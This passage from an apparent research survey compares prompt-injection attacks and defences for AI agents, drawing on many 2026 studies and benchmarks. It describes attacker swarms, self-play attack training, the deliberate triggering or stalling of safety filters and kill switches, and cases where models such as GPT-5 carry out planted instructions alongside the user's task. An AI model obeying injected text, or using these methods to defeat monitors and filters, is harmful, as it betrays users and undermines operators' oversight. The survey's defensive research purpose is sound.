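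Those 74 attacks would still fail if the model ignored the injection, as current Claude models nearly always did in the commissioned test. The two results are compatible because the model stops almost every attack and the checker would stop most of the rest.

The checker's leniency also reduces wrongful refusals. Auto mode refused 1.3 to 2.5 percent of the calls that the agent was entitled to make, while the other four defences refused 5 to 32 percent of the same calls with the same deciding model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to auto mode, because Anthropic built it for coding and AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, travel, Slack and office work. Sharma and colleagues also presented each call to auto mode without the steps that would normally come before it.

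*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026. The attack worked against auto mode about 80 percent of the time, and in a few runs the checker blocked the agent's own attempt to clean up. A reader objected that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent misunderstands the setting it works in.

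The blocked clean-up shows a weakness in the design. If an agent's command to stop a harmful program has to pass the same check as any other action, the checker can block it. An operator needs a way to stop the program without the checker's approval. Rehberger and Willison recommend running agents in a sandbox, which limits the damage when a check fails. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

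### Triggering a shutdown on purpose

An attacker can deliberately trigger a kill switch that reacts to suspicious text. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes context bombing, a Tracebit technique that uses this weakness against attackers. The defender places text beside passwords and other secrets. When an attacking agent reads the text, it triggers the agent's safeguards and the agent shuts down. Schneier points out that this works only on models that have safeguards. SecurityBrief UK reports that results varied between models and that Tracebit intends the technique to hinder attackers, not to stop all of them.

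Someone could probably use the same technique against a production system. The shop's agents have safeguards too, and its filter agents are meant to react to suspicious text. A customer who couldn't steal the customer list might still be able to write delivery notes that shut the agents down whenever they read the order. Tracebit tested agents that were carrying out attacks, so its results don't show how often this would work against a business's own agents. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already studied the broader idea of attackers deliberately causing false positives to deny people a service.

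Hostile text can also stall a filter without triggering it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that such text could make responses in a multi-agent system up to 148 times slower, and that one document could delay every agent sharing the same filter.

If the system then lets the waiting actions through, which engineers call failing open, the attacker has in effect switched off the filter. The alternative is to refuse them, or fail closed, which is safer where a wrong action could leak customer data but allows anyone who can delay the guard to stop the work. Auto mode fails closed when Anthropic's server is reviewing a session and returns no verdict on an action.

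An attacker gains less from deliberately triggering a defence when the response is narrow. If a shop's system finds suspicious delivery notes and drops only that order, the attacker has cancelled only their own email, whereas halting the whole run would let one order hold up every customer. Limits on repeated refusals can cause the same problem in unattended runs. If a run ends after three refusals in a row, an injection could end it by making the agent propose three harmful actions, even if the checker blocks them all.

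Legitimate agents can also trigger a kill switch when nobody has attacked them. In another of Ghifiardi's group tests, an agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi concludes that using the fake key is strong evidence of an attack but not proof, and recommends responses that affect only one agent and are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension.

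## Whether more capable models resist injection better

An operator can replace a filter agent's model whenever a better one comes out, so filters should improve as models do. Attack success rates have fallen with newer models, but this could have several causes. The newer models are more capable in general, their developers have trained them specifically against injection, and some tests use attacks so old that any recent model resists them. If general capability is the cause, every upgrade makes a filter safer, whereas if the training is the cause, only some upgrades do. Outdated tests may also make the improvement look larger than it is.

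### A competition with 272,000 attempts

One large public comparison of models comes from a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

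Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a screen. The participant could fill in one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. Participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide that action from the user. The site hid the models' names so that participants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

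Among the Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were more robust. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts on Opus, 1.0 percent on Sonnet and 1.3 percent on Haiku. The link was much weaker across all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi.

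Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The evidence fits this but doesn't prove it, because with 13 models the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong benefit from capability remains possible. Kurakin and colleagues cite recent evidence that attacks found by automated optimisation work less well against larger, newer models, though those models differ in training as well as size.

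Participants broke even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. On every model, successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

The competition also showed how a benchmark can become outdated as models improve. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, so a test made only from those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model.

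### When the more capable model does worse

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, such as debugging and deploying software. They planted 56 prewritten attacks in files, settings and program output. A judge model decided whether the attack had changed what the agent did, and scripts checked separately for concrete damage, such as altered credentials. The table shows the results for four OpenAI models.

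| Model | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (scripts) | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |

Attacks succeeded about three times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-5-Nano, a smaller and less capable model. Nguyen and colleagues think GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for necessary steps and carried them out alongside the user's request. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. In the online shop, such an agent would email the late customers as asked, but would also send the customer list to the attacker.

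A weak model might also resist some attacks only because it can't carry them out, but that can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.2-3B completed just 17.5 percent of ordinary tasks, yet the judge found that injections had worked in 29.9 percent of its attacked runs. Across models, general knowledge scores had about the same weak link to robustness as in the competition (a correlation of −0.28).

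Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short. The surrounding software also affected the results. When the researchers replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks, only 22 percent worked again. The figure for GPT-5 therefore describes that model in one simple test setup, not in a commercial product.

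### Injections on real web pages

In both of those tests, researchers wrote the attacks or invited people to write them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) instead searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for injections that were already online, and confirmed 15,387 on 11,722 pages. Website operators had written most of the injections found in the main search themselves, in some cases to deter or detect AI crawlers. Across all the searches, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections.

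They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page in four formats. Small models followed the injection in 4.2 percent of runs, large open models in 1.2 percent, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6 percent each. The small models did clearly worse than the rest, but above that size, larger models did not consistently do better.

Models also followed injections less often when they received a page's HTML code (1.1 percent of runs) than when they received plain text (3.9 percent). The HTML can reveal that the page's author hid the instruction from human readers. These figures overstate the difference, because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model to read.

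These low rates are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Khodayari and colleagues found the injections by searching for phrases known from earlier attacks, and developers have had the longest time to train models against those phrases. The models also had no tools, so an injection could only spoil a summary.

### Changing the training and keeping the model

The clearest way to separate the effect of training from that of capability is to train one model in different ways. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-8B. Attacks on the original model succeeded 17.0 percent of the time, and instructing it to look for injections reduced this only to 14.8 percent. After the model was trained on its own failures and given the same instruction, attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time.

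The choice of training attacks also matters. Meta trained its SecAlign models to resist injection, but only on weak attacks. *SecPO* (2026) describes a different method whose training includes strong attacks, which an automated attacker refined over up to 240 tries. The most successful of three recent adaptive attacks had a success rate of 13.3 percent against the resulting model and 94.0 percent against Meta-SecAlign. The two models also differ in how they learn from the attacks, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap.

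### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied this idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, a defender, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal for the attacker.
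2. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything a real outsider couldn't control.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The software then updates both models.

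As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. In early trials with one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a separate controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the same kind of small defender against each of three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks first, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the third was the most robust, which is good evidence that the training itself helped.

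GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent of direct injections that imitated a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's own announcement, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections and that its ordinary abilities did not suffer.

Progress on unfamiliar attacks was slower. Wallace and colleagues kept some kinds of task, and the strongest half of one set of attacks, out of GPT-5.6's training and used them as tests. Its resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50 percent to 89 percent, although scoring errors meant that even a perfect model could not have reached 100 percent. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images or take several turns.

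The 0.05 percent doesn't carry over to other attacks either. In the test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19 percent of indirect injection attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when no reviewer checked its actions.

GPT-Red also shows how much a model's apparent robustness depends on who attacks it. OpenAI reports that in a copy of the competition's scenarios, human participants had beaten GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of scenarios and GPT-Red beat it in 84 percent. GPT-5.6 resisted all the competition's human-written attacks except one that the grader had scored wrongly. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for those scenarios, slightly under 4 percent succeeded.

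### When more training attacks don't help

A larger collection of successful attacks doesn't always make better training material. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and collected 4,282.

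He and colleagues then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. They used two small models and two training methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and imitation of safe behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack worked on. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed themselves.

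| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, and with 40 tasks, even that could be due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the team chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are high by design.

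The explanation He and colleagues propose is that attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, it can keep earning rewards by using the trick on other tasks. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can score well by rephrasing the same trick. The defender then sees thousands of versions of a few tricks and learns little about others.

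To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and they reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They scored how well the list explained attacks from another source, from 0 to 1. With RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at around 0.2. With PISmith's attacks, it stopped rising after the first two rounds. Both tools kept finding successful attacks, but those attacks added few new strategies.

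PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and *E* is the score for how well known strategies explain it. A successful attack that uses a known strategy therefore earns almost nothing extra. This attacker reached a score of about 0.6 and produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if the attacks are varied.

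Some of the resistance in the table came with worse performance on ordinary tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, imitation training with the two older collections cut the share completed from 40 percent to about 16 percent. PIPETTE's full method, which also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, avoided that loss.

The full method also worked on larger models. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B was easier to hijack than Llama-3.1-8B, although it is much better at ordinary tasks. An attacker with up to 248 tries per task succeeded on 70 percent of tasks with Qwen and 17.5 percent with Llama. After training, the rates fell to 5 percent for Qwen and 2.5 percent for Llama.

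### The newest figures from developers

Developers' results continue to improve. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. By contrast, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in about a third of scenarios when Kurakin and colleagues allowed 320 attempts.

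A single attack success rate can't describe a model's resistance to injection, because the rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1 percent. The model also withstood about 6,000 emailed attempts in the public challenge Willison described. That result shows it could protect one secret from people sending emails, but is little evidence of how it would handle a hostile website.

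The attackers' skill matters as much as the setting. In the competition, which included beginners' attempts and usually required concealment, 0.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. In a different Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and is vulnerable to others.

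None of these figures separates the effect of capability from that of training to resist injection. Each new model differs from the last in both, and developers don't publish results for a version without that training.

### Whether a filter agent inherits the gains

All of these tests measured single models carrying out tasks. A filter agent built on one of these models would have to avoid obeying the text it inspects and also report that something is wrong. The ability to avoid obeying should carry over, because the filter reads the same kind of text, but the ability to report may not. GPT-Red's defenders earned rewards for ignoring an injection and finishing the user's task, which doesn't require them to report anything.

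The study of real web pages suggests that a model can resist injections without reliably pointing them out. Closed models followed an injection in 0.6 percent of runs but pointed it out in only 25 percent. Small models pointed it out in 5 percent. Nobody had asked the models to look for injections, so a dedicated filter should do better. In six runs, though, a model identified the injection and still followed it.

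Existing guard models offer limited protection. On a set of INFUSE tasks chosen because agents were most vulnerable on them, attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time without a defence and about 44 percent with either Qwen Guard or Llama Guard. These models screen conversations for harmful content, so they may miss an injected request that looks harmless. An explicit warning in the working agent's own instructions cut the rate to 14 percent, although a similar instruction barely helped Qwen3-8B in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*.

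He and colleagues compared their trained version of a small agent, Qwen3-4B, with an untrained one behind a filter. Prewritten attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time on the trained agent, 3.3 percent behind the filter PIGuard and 10.3 percent behind PromptGuard. The trained agent also completed 58 percent of users' tasks under attack, compared with 34 percent behind PIGuard and 26 percent behind PromptGuard. The filters led to fewer completed tasks because they discard the whole tool result when they flag it, including data the user needs. A filter built on a frontier model might do much better than these two, but neither study tested one.

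A strong filter might still miss the attacks that succeed against the working agent, even if it runs on another company's model. In the competition, the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models at least 44 percent of the time.

More capable models can be easier to hijack in multi-agent systems too. On the MultiAgentDojo benchmark without the CaMeL defense, attacks succeeded over ten times as often with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

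## Testing the defence against more skilled attackers

A test measures resistance only to the attackers who took part in it, and both attackers and defenders can switch to better models. To study this, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the attacking model and the target model separately in November 2026 and recorded how often each target resisted the attacks.

By mid-2025, older collections of prewritten attacks no longer worked on new models. By autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Either the models had become able to resist nearly all prompt injection, or the attacks had stopped improving.

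### A hundred harmless requests

Gemini generated the test's 100 scenarios, and automatic checks screened them. In each, the target model has tools from two unrelated fields. The user's request needs tools from only one field and takes several calls, each using data from an earlier call. The attacker wants a single call to a tool from the other field. The injection goes into the result of the last call the user's task requires, and the software scores only what the model does next.

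The score tells the attacker how close it came:

- A response that doesn't call the tool the attacker wants scores 0.
- Calling the right tool earns 0.4.
- The details in the call, such as a date or an amount, share the remaining 0.6 equally. A detail with the right label but the wrong value earns a tenth of its share.

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to record two blood-pressure readings and a heart rate. Each correct value is worth 0.2, so a call with the right pressures and the wrong heart rate scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.82. An attack succeeds only if it scores above 0.99, so in practice the whole call must be right.

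The attacker's goals are harmless, so a model can't do well just by recognising danger, as it can on AgentDojo and most other earlier benchmarks. This probably makes attacks succeed more often than if the goal were a large payment, because a model may be less careful with a harmless request.

The attacker's goal in the test never has anything to do with the user's task, which makes the unwanted action easy for some filters to spot. A checker that compares each action with the user's request should notice a health record in the middle of a tutoring booking. In the online shop, an attacker would want the email agent to send an email, which is much harder to tell apart from the agent's real work.

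### How the attacking swarm works

The attacker is itself a swarm of eight two-agent teams, all running on the same model. Each agent can test up to 20 injections, so the swarm has at most 320 tries per scenario.

1. Each team receives a strategy from a database, with examples that worked before. Its agents may depart from it.
2. An agent writes an injection and tests it on the target. The software returns the score and the target's response.
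3. The agent can look up the best attempts so far, both in its own team and across all teams.
4. It can post notes for its teammate, and read summaries of the other teams' notes.
5. The search stops when an injection succeeds or every agent has used up its tries.

Kurakin and colleagues don't report a run in which a single agent had all 320 tries, so their results don't show how much of the swarm's performance came from teamwork.

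### Better attackers against the same targets

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted. The attackers had 150 tries, except in the last column, where they had the full 320.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking | 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
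| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, and Argon was much better. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted copies of itself in 73 percent of scenarios and Argon in 34 percent. A shop that had chosen 3.8 Flash for the 73 percent figure would have lost more than half of that protection when Argon came out, without changing its own system.

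In Argon's row, no Flash attacker broke any scenario within 150 tries, but an Argon attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within 320. A developer who had tested Argon only with Flash models might have called it immune.

The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted even the weakest attacker in fewer than one in ten scenarios. This matters to anyone planning to build filter agents on such models to save money, although the models in this test were doing tasks rather than looking for injections.

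With 100 scenarios, chance can move these figures by up to about ten percentage points. The study also gives two values for how often 3.6 Flash resists attacks from 3.8 Flash, 11 percent and 17 percent, without explaining the difference.

### When both sides use the same model

The multi-agent defence depends on checkers improving at least as fast as attacks. The best evidence for working models comes from tests in which the same model was both attacker and target. Across four successive Gemini models, resistance was 17, 82, 73 and 87 percent. If attack and defence had improved at the same pace, resistance would have stayed flat.

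Nearly all of the gain came in one step, from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash. The later changes are small enough to be chance. Between 3.7 Flash and Argon, attack and defence both became much stronger, but defence didn't clearly pull ahead. It did keep pace with attack in this series, which is roughly what the premise requires.

All four models come from one developer, and only the first three are Flash models. The attackers were general-purpose models. A model trained specifically to attack, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, might give the attacker the advantage.

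In practice, attackers and defenders will often have models of different ages. When the target was one model newer than its attacker, it resisted in 79, 77 and 100 percent of scenarios. When it was one model older, it resisted in 13, 70 and 34 percent. An operator who is slow to upgrade may therefore benefit little from defences keeping pace with attacks.

### From 150 tries to 320

Argon's resistance to itself fell from 87 percent at 150 tries to 66 percent at 320. If scenarios had kept breaking at a constant rate per try, the share still standing at 320 would have been

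0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.74

or 74 percent. Instead, 13 scenarios fell in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170. Among scenarios still standing, the success rate per try rose from about 0.09 to 0.16 percent.

Normally the rate should fall, because the easiest scenarios break first. It may have risen because the attackers learned during the search. Kurakin and colleagues observed that once Argon's agents had worked through the prepared strategies, they checked the shared results more often than weaker attackers did and converged on promising ideas sooner. But the numbers are small, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The same formula predicts 10 percent for 3.8 Flash and 8 percent for 3.7 Flash, close to the measured 10 and 6 percent, so the later tries were not unusually productive against those two targets.

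In either case, the success rate of attacks on Argon showed no sign of levelling off. The resistance rate at 320 tries does not establish how much an attacker might achieve with several thousand.

### Learning from one target to the next

In the main tests, the database of strategies stayed the same throughout. Kurakin and colleagues also let attackers start with an empty database and add each successful strategy as they went. Against 3.8 Flash, this had a large effect:

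| Attacker | Prepared, never updated | Empty, never updated | Empty, updated after each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 35% | 5% |

The prepared strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to Argon. Both attackers did better when they learned from earlier successes, and 3.8 Flash then resisted Argon in only 5 percent of scenarios. A criminal who attacks many shops running the same software could learn in the same way, so the main results probably understate what a persistent attacker can do. Kurakin and colleagues report no such test with Argon as the target.

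Attackers also did better when they could read the target's reasoning. With 3.8 Flash attacking, access to the reasoning lowered 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73 to 61 percent and Argon's from 100 to 92 percent. A system that displays its agents' reasoning to outsiders may help attackers.

### Hacking skill as a warning sign

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models good at other kinds of cyberattack are also good at prompt injection. They compared attackers by their scores on the hacking benchmark in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code and the change that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build a working attack on the unfixed version.

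Most earlier benchmarks recorded only whether an attack worked. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for partial progress, in five tiers:

1. reaching the flawed code;
2. triggering the flaw;
3. controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws;
4. reading or changing memory outside the sandbox;
5. taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

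Ordinary software checks each flag and uses random values, so a model can't pass by printing an expected answer. In May 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, and no public model did so on any of them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the overall score is the average share of flags a model earns.

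The table compares five attackers' scores with how often two targets resisted them within 150 tries.

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | 3.6 Flash resisted | 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 17.0% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 9.0% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 3.0% | 87.0% |

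The rank correlation between an attacker's hacking score and 3.6 Flash's resistance to it is −0.9, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. With five models, a correlation this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The correlation weakens to −0.8 with the study's other figure for 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, 11 percent. GLM-5.3 also scored far higher than Kimi K3 on hacking but was no better an attacker here.

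General capability could explain the link, since a more capable model should do better on both tests. Each test also rewards a model for trying something, reading a partial score and building on it. A jump in a new model's hacking score is therefore a good reason to repeat injection tests with that model as the attacker, but it can't replace those tests.

The table also shows that open-weight models can be useful to attackers even though they resist attacks poorly. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3 percent of Argon's scenarios, and people can run such models on their own machines, where a provider can't monitor them.

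### What weaker attackers miss

Earlier automated attacks suggest how much the attacker matters. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted two jailbreaking methods and tested them on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. GCG uses the target model's internal workings to choose strings of word fragments. TAP, which doesn't need that access, has an attacking model write several injections and a second model score the target's responses. The attacking model then develops the most promising injections over up to five rounds.

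TAP succeeded more often than GCG despite having less access to the model. On the small model Qwen3-4B, TAP's best version succeeded in 45 percent of attempts and GCG's best in 24 percent. GCG attacks developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore gains little from developing GCG attacks on a small open model if the shop runs a frontier model.

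Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in about 5 percent of attempts. But when the attacker wrote reusable injections for many tasks at once and repeated the search four times, at least one attempt succeeded on 30 percent of the pairs. These reusable injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 0.4 percent when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Most of the apparent robustness in the second test came from the attacker's weakness.

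Hofer and colleagues also found that safety training can make a model a less effective attacker. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker, about 47 percent of the injections left at the end of unsuccessful searches were empty or contained a refusal, and some included a warning to the target that they were malicious. Changing the attacker's instructions and scoring reduced the 47 percent to 23 percent, so the training slowed the attacks but did not prevent them.

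In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to attack each AgentDojo task in up to 260 tries. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded on 58 percent of tasks, compared with 24 percent for the best prewritten attack. Against GPT-5-nano, the figures were 11 percent and under 2 percent. These targets are older models, but the results suggest that specialised training can partly make up for an attacker's lack of general capability.

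More recently, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) ran four automated attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The best one broke six, with up to 529 tries at each, and a single prewritten attack had already broken four. The best attacker ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model well behind the frontier. Argon had perfect scores until a stronger model attacked it, so this test can't show whether Haiku would hold out against a stronger attacker.

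Even a capable attacker can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood attack in 60 percent of scenarios when the attacker could try anything, but in only 36 percent when the attacker was limited to one family of techniques. Both attackers had 150 tries. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same techniques but evidently didn't try them enough. A thorough test should therefore include both attackers that concentrate on one approach and attackers that search freely.

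The number of tries is also a rough measure of effort. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, one attacker used about 24 times as much computing power per try as another, so a budget of 320 tries may be generous or small depending on the attacker.

### With the outside defences on

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety classifiers and other outside defences in their main tests of Gemini, and each target was a single agent. The study therefore measures how well models resist prompt injection by themselves. A model that scored poorly might fail less often with a system of filters built around it.

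In one comparison, the defences stayed on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, as provided through Google's cloud service, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six, with up to 25 tries at each. A publicly available attacker succeeded in two. With so small a sample, GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

In the main test, the same attacker broke 89 percent of scenarios against the same model without those defences. The difference can't all be credited to the defences, because the main test allowed 150 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, about 31 percent of its scenarios would have been broken within 25 tries. AgentDojo's openly malicious goals could explain some of the remaining gap, because models can refuse them as dangerous. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the defences.

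The attacker's skill can change which individual defence looks best. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the strongest earlier attack succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against a defence called DataFilter and 18.1 percent against another called PIGuard. AutoDojo's own adaptive attacker succeeded 33.4 percent of the time against DataFilter and 28.0 percent against PIGuard. A buyer who relied on the earlier attacks would have chosen DataFilter, which did worse against the adaptive attacker.

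Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls, did much better. The strongest earlier attack succeeded against it 5.1 percent of the time, and AutoDojo's attack succeeded 7.7 percent of the time. Progent's weak point is that a language model can extend the list after reading tool results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Progent's developers attacked this model and reported attack success rates of about 0.5 to 4.2 percent.

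*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended systems against an attacking model that tried to extract secrets, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The best defence was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But code can easily recognise a known secret. The shop's emails have to contain customers' details, so its filter would have to determine which details belong in which message.

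### Adaptive tests of whole systems

The medical study by Sakib and colleagues is still the closest thing to an adaptive test of a complete multi-agent defence. When their defence protected the MDAgents team, prewritten attacks succeeded in 3.7 percent of cases, but an attacker who revised the injection succeeded in 27 to 31 percent. Testing with only prewritten attacks would therefore have made the defence look several times safer than it was.

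The medical team only answered questions, however, so the test had no tool calls to block and no agents to isolate.

In other tests of multi-agent defences, the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Paul and Nandy tested their four layers of defence with a fixed set of attack texts. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an attack success rate of zero on their benchmark may reflect the attacks it contains and doesn't prove immunity to stronger ones. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee about the agents' plans doesn't rest on that benchmark, however. No published study appears to have tested a complete multi-agent defence with working tools against an attacking swarm.

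Existing methods would allow such a test. Kurakin and colleagues designed their swarm to work with any scoring function, so a tester could run the whole shop on each try, with its filters and kill switch on, and score the attack by what reached the outside world. Each try would take longer and cost more because it would involve several agents. The tester would also have to decide what the attacker sees. A customer writing in a delivery-notes field would not normally receive a score or a copy of the agent's response.

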